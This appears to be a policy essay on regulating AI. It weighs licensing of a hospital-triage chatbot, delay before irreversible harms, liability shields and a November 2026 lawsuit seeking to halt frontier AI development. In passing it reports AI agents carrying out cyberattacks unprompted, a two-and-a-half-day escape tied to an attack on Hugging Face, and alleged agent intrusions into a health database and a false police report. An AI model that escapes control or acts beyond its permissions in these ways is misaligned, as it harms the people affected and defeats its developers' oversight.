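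Licensing should be the main aim when regulating a chatbot that advises patients whether to go to hospital, because nearly everyone agrees on its purpose and few patients can tell whether its advice is good. The chatbot has a stated use, so an agency can test it on past cases where doctors know the right answer, and the FDA already regulates AI in medical devices.

The agency would still face a value judgement. Out of a million consultations a year, let 10,000 be emergencies. The developer can set the chatbot to be relaxed or cautious:

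| Setting | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary hospital visits |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed: misses 5%, wrongly sends in 5% of the rest | 500 | 49,500 |
| Cautious: misses 2%, wrongly sends in 15% of the rest | 200 | 148,500 |

The cautious setting catches 300 more emergencies but leads to 99,000 extra visits, or 330 for each additional emergency caught. A patient with chest pain and a nurse in a crowded hospital might reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it. The agency could ask a panel of patients and hospital staff what ratio they would accept, then test chatbots against that ratio.

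A licence that depends on a chatbot's stated use won't cover the general-purpose chatbots that many patients will consult, because nobody sells those as medical products. Guha and colleagues recommend a reporting system for harmful AI behaviour, such as misdiagnosis by medical AI. Such a system could collect reports about both medical and general-purpose chatbots and show whether the general-purpose ones need their own rules.

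Licensing should also be the main aim for a frontier model that can help with cyberattacks, since strangers bear much of the risk and a developer cannot recall a stolen or published model. But a licence that applied only at release would not cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, because the models involved were still experimental and inside OpenAI. The licence would need conditions on how developers test and use models internally, which Amodei's November outline would also cover. Companies' own risk management is also essential, because a regulator that visits every few months can't stop an escape that lasts two and a half days.

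Guha and colleagues were sceptical of licences for advanced models in 2023 because they thought licences might entrench large companies and shut out independent researchers. They also thought openness had made software safer, and one project that scans freely available programs has found more than 30,000 faults. They compared the alarm about AI-designed weapons to an earlier panic about amateur biologists, but the comparison doesn't fit cyberattacks well, because AI agents have now carried them out without instructions from a person. Their argument for openness is still sound, and a licensing agency could act on it by giving independent researchers early access to models.

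### When the harm is irreversible

A delay is more valuable when a mistake can't be undone. Imagine a model that would bring $10 billion of benefits in its first year but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $2 trillion. A year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous. Waiting gives up at most $10 billion and avoids an expected loss of

0.01 × $2,000 billion = $20 billion

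so it is better to wait. If people could notice the problem early and repair most of the damage, leaving a loss of $100 billion, the expected loss would be only $1 billion and it would be better to release the model and watch it.

The argument for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. In the example of the $2 trillion disaster, the year of testing must have at least a 50% chance of exposing a dangerous model, or the delay costs more than it saves. Supporters of a pause or a licence therefore have to explain both what the tests would find and how bad the disaster would be.

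The case for checking an AI system before release is strongest when its first serious mistake could also be its largest. The case is weaker when irreversible harms happen to one person at a time. A chatbot's bad advice can lead to a patient's death, but an agency that hears of the first few such mistakes can withdraw the chatbot before it harms thousands more.

For catastrophic risks, then, licensing should take priority, even if democratic oversight or private risk management normally would. Strangers who might die have at least as strong a claim to help decide what risk is acceptable as people who might lose a job, but they can see less of the evidence because some of it would help attackers. They therefore have to have their say mostly beforehand, by helping to set the standard that the agency applies.

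### Compensation, rights and refusing to use AI

Suppose a public standard lets hiring tools reject up to 2% of qualified applicants. A tool that screens 100,000 qualified applicants can wrongly reject 2,000 of them and meet the standard. A regulator would record this as a success, but each of those 2,000 people may have missed out on a job. None of the three aims includes compensating them, because each is mainly about how many people a system harms.

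Individual rights to notice, an explanation and human review, like those in Washington's SB 5116, could give an applicant some protection. These rights would take little work to honor where few people used them. If 10% of the 2,000 asked for a review and each review took an hour, the reviews would take 200 hours a year. But people who were rightly rejected would ask too, and applicants who don't know they were qualified may not ask. Individual rights therefore work best alongside audits, which can find errors that no individual would notice.

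Regulation with any of these three aims also tends to leave out the option of not using a system. A licensing agency could find a patient chatbot safe enough without asking whether the clinic should have kept its nurses. A law on AI could partly fix this by borrowing from environmental law, which requires an impact statement to cover what would happen if the project did not go ahead. Individual patients could also have a right to speak to a nurse instead, though the clinic would then have to keep paying for one.

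### Whether compliance should protect companies from lawsuits

Liability can provide the missing compensation and also correct a regulator's mistakes. If an agency overlooks a danger, lawsuits by injured people give the company a reason to fix the danger before the agency changes its rules. Kaminski calls this a feedback loop and says the version of risk regulation that lawmakers usually apply to AI lacks it.

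People disagree about whether a company that followed the rules should still be liable for harm it causes. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think it should be if the company was careless, but neither thinks liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz doubts that it would give companies strong enough incentives.

The case for shielding compliant companies from liability is that a company needs to know what the law requires. Even if experts at an agency approve a cautious setting for a chatbot, a jury that hears only about one patient who waited eight hours in a crowded hospital may decide that the setting was unreasonable. If the company chooses a more relaxed setting, another jury may find it liable for the death of a patient whom the chatbot told to go home. A shield would also reward companies for complying.

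The case against shielding compliant developers from liability is that rules become outdated. Suppose a developer discovers after approval that a $3 million repair would prevent $5 million of expected harm to patients. If compliance protects it from all liability, it has no financial reason to make the repair until the agency orders it. It would have one if courts would make it pay for more than 60% of the harm.

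In American law, FDA approval of a medical product blocks some state lawsuits over its safety but not others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full approval of a medical device blocks many such suits. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection keep her award against the drug's maker, even though the FDA had approved the warning label. The rulings differed largely because the statutes on devices and drugs are worded differently, so legislators writing an AI law can choose either result.

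The case for shielding a company from lawsuits is stronger when an agency, rather than the company, decided which precautions to take. Some protection is reasonable for a company that told an agency everything it knew and followed the agency's instructions, as long as the protection ends when the company learns of a new danger. The same protection would make little sense under a law like California's SB 53, where the developer writes its own safety framework. A company could then promise very little, keep its promise and be immune from lawsuits. Courts could still treat compliance as evidence, but not proof, that the company was careful.

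### The lawsuit of November 2026

Liability normally follows an injury, but on November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to act before one occurs. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the groups want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into such systems on their own.

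The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unlawful or unfair business practices, and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the groups call unlawful include pursuing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. In their complaint, they also cite the attack on Hugging Face and allege that AI agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

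The lawsuit against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tries to get through a court what regulation does not offer. No federal agency has a statutory duty to hear the public before a company trains a new frontier model, and the public had no vote on the companies' safety frameworks. The complaint, quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), states that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". A court is also the kind of forum that accountability requires.

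The plaintiffs face serious legal obstacles. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that such spending can count as a loss, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna. But California judges may decline a case under this law if it would make them do a regulator's job, and this case looks very much like it would, because they would have to decide how capable AI should be allowed to become.

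A court is also an odd place to represent the public. Nobody elected the four groups, and a judge would hear from them and the companies but not from patients who hope for new medicines. A court order would also leave developers outside the case free to continue.

The candour objection also applies to the complaint's use of executives' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". If such statements help plaintiffs win, executives may stop making them. Companies that sell shares would still have to disclose serious risks to investors, so some of this evidence would remain available.

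State governments have brought narrower cases. California's attorney general announced a suit against OpenAI three days later. It concerns an attack that has already happened, so the state does not have to prove how likely a future catastrophe is. The state seeks penalties and court orders rather than damages for Hugging Face. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the court in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. After that request, according to Claims Journal, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing suggests that lawsuits can pressure a developer before any judge rules, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for the pause.

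Lawsuits can also push companies in opposite directions. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate case that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Different plaintiffs are therefore suing the same companies for going too fast and for agreeing to slow down. Congress could resolve the conflict by setting a pace in law or letting an agency set one.
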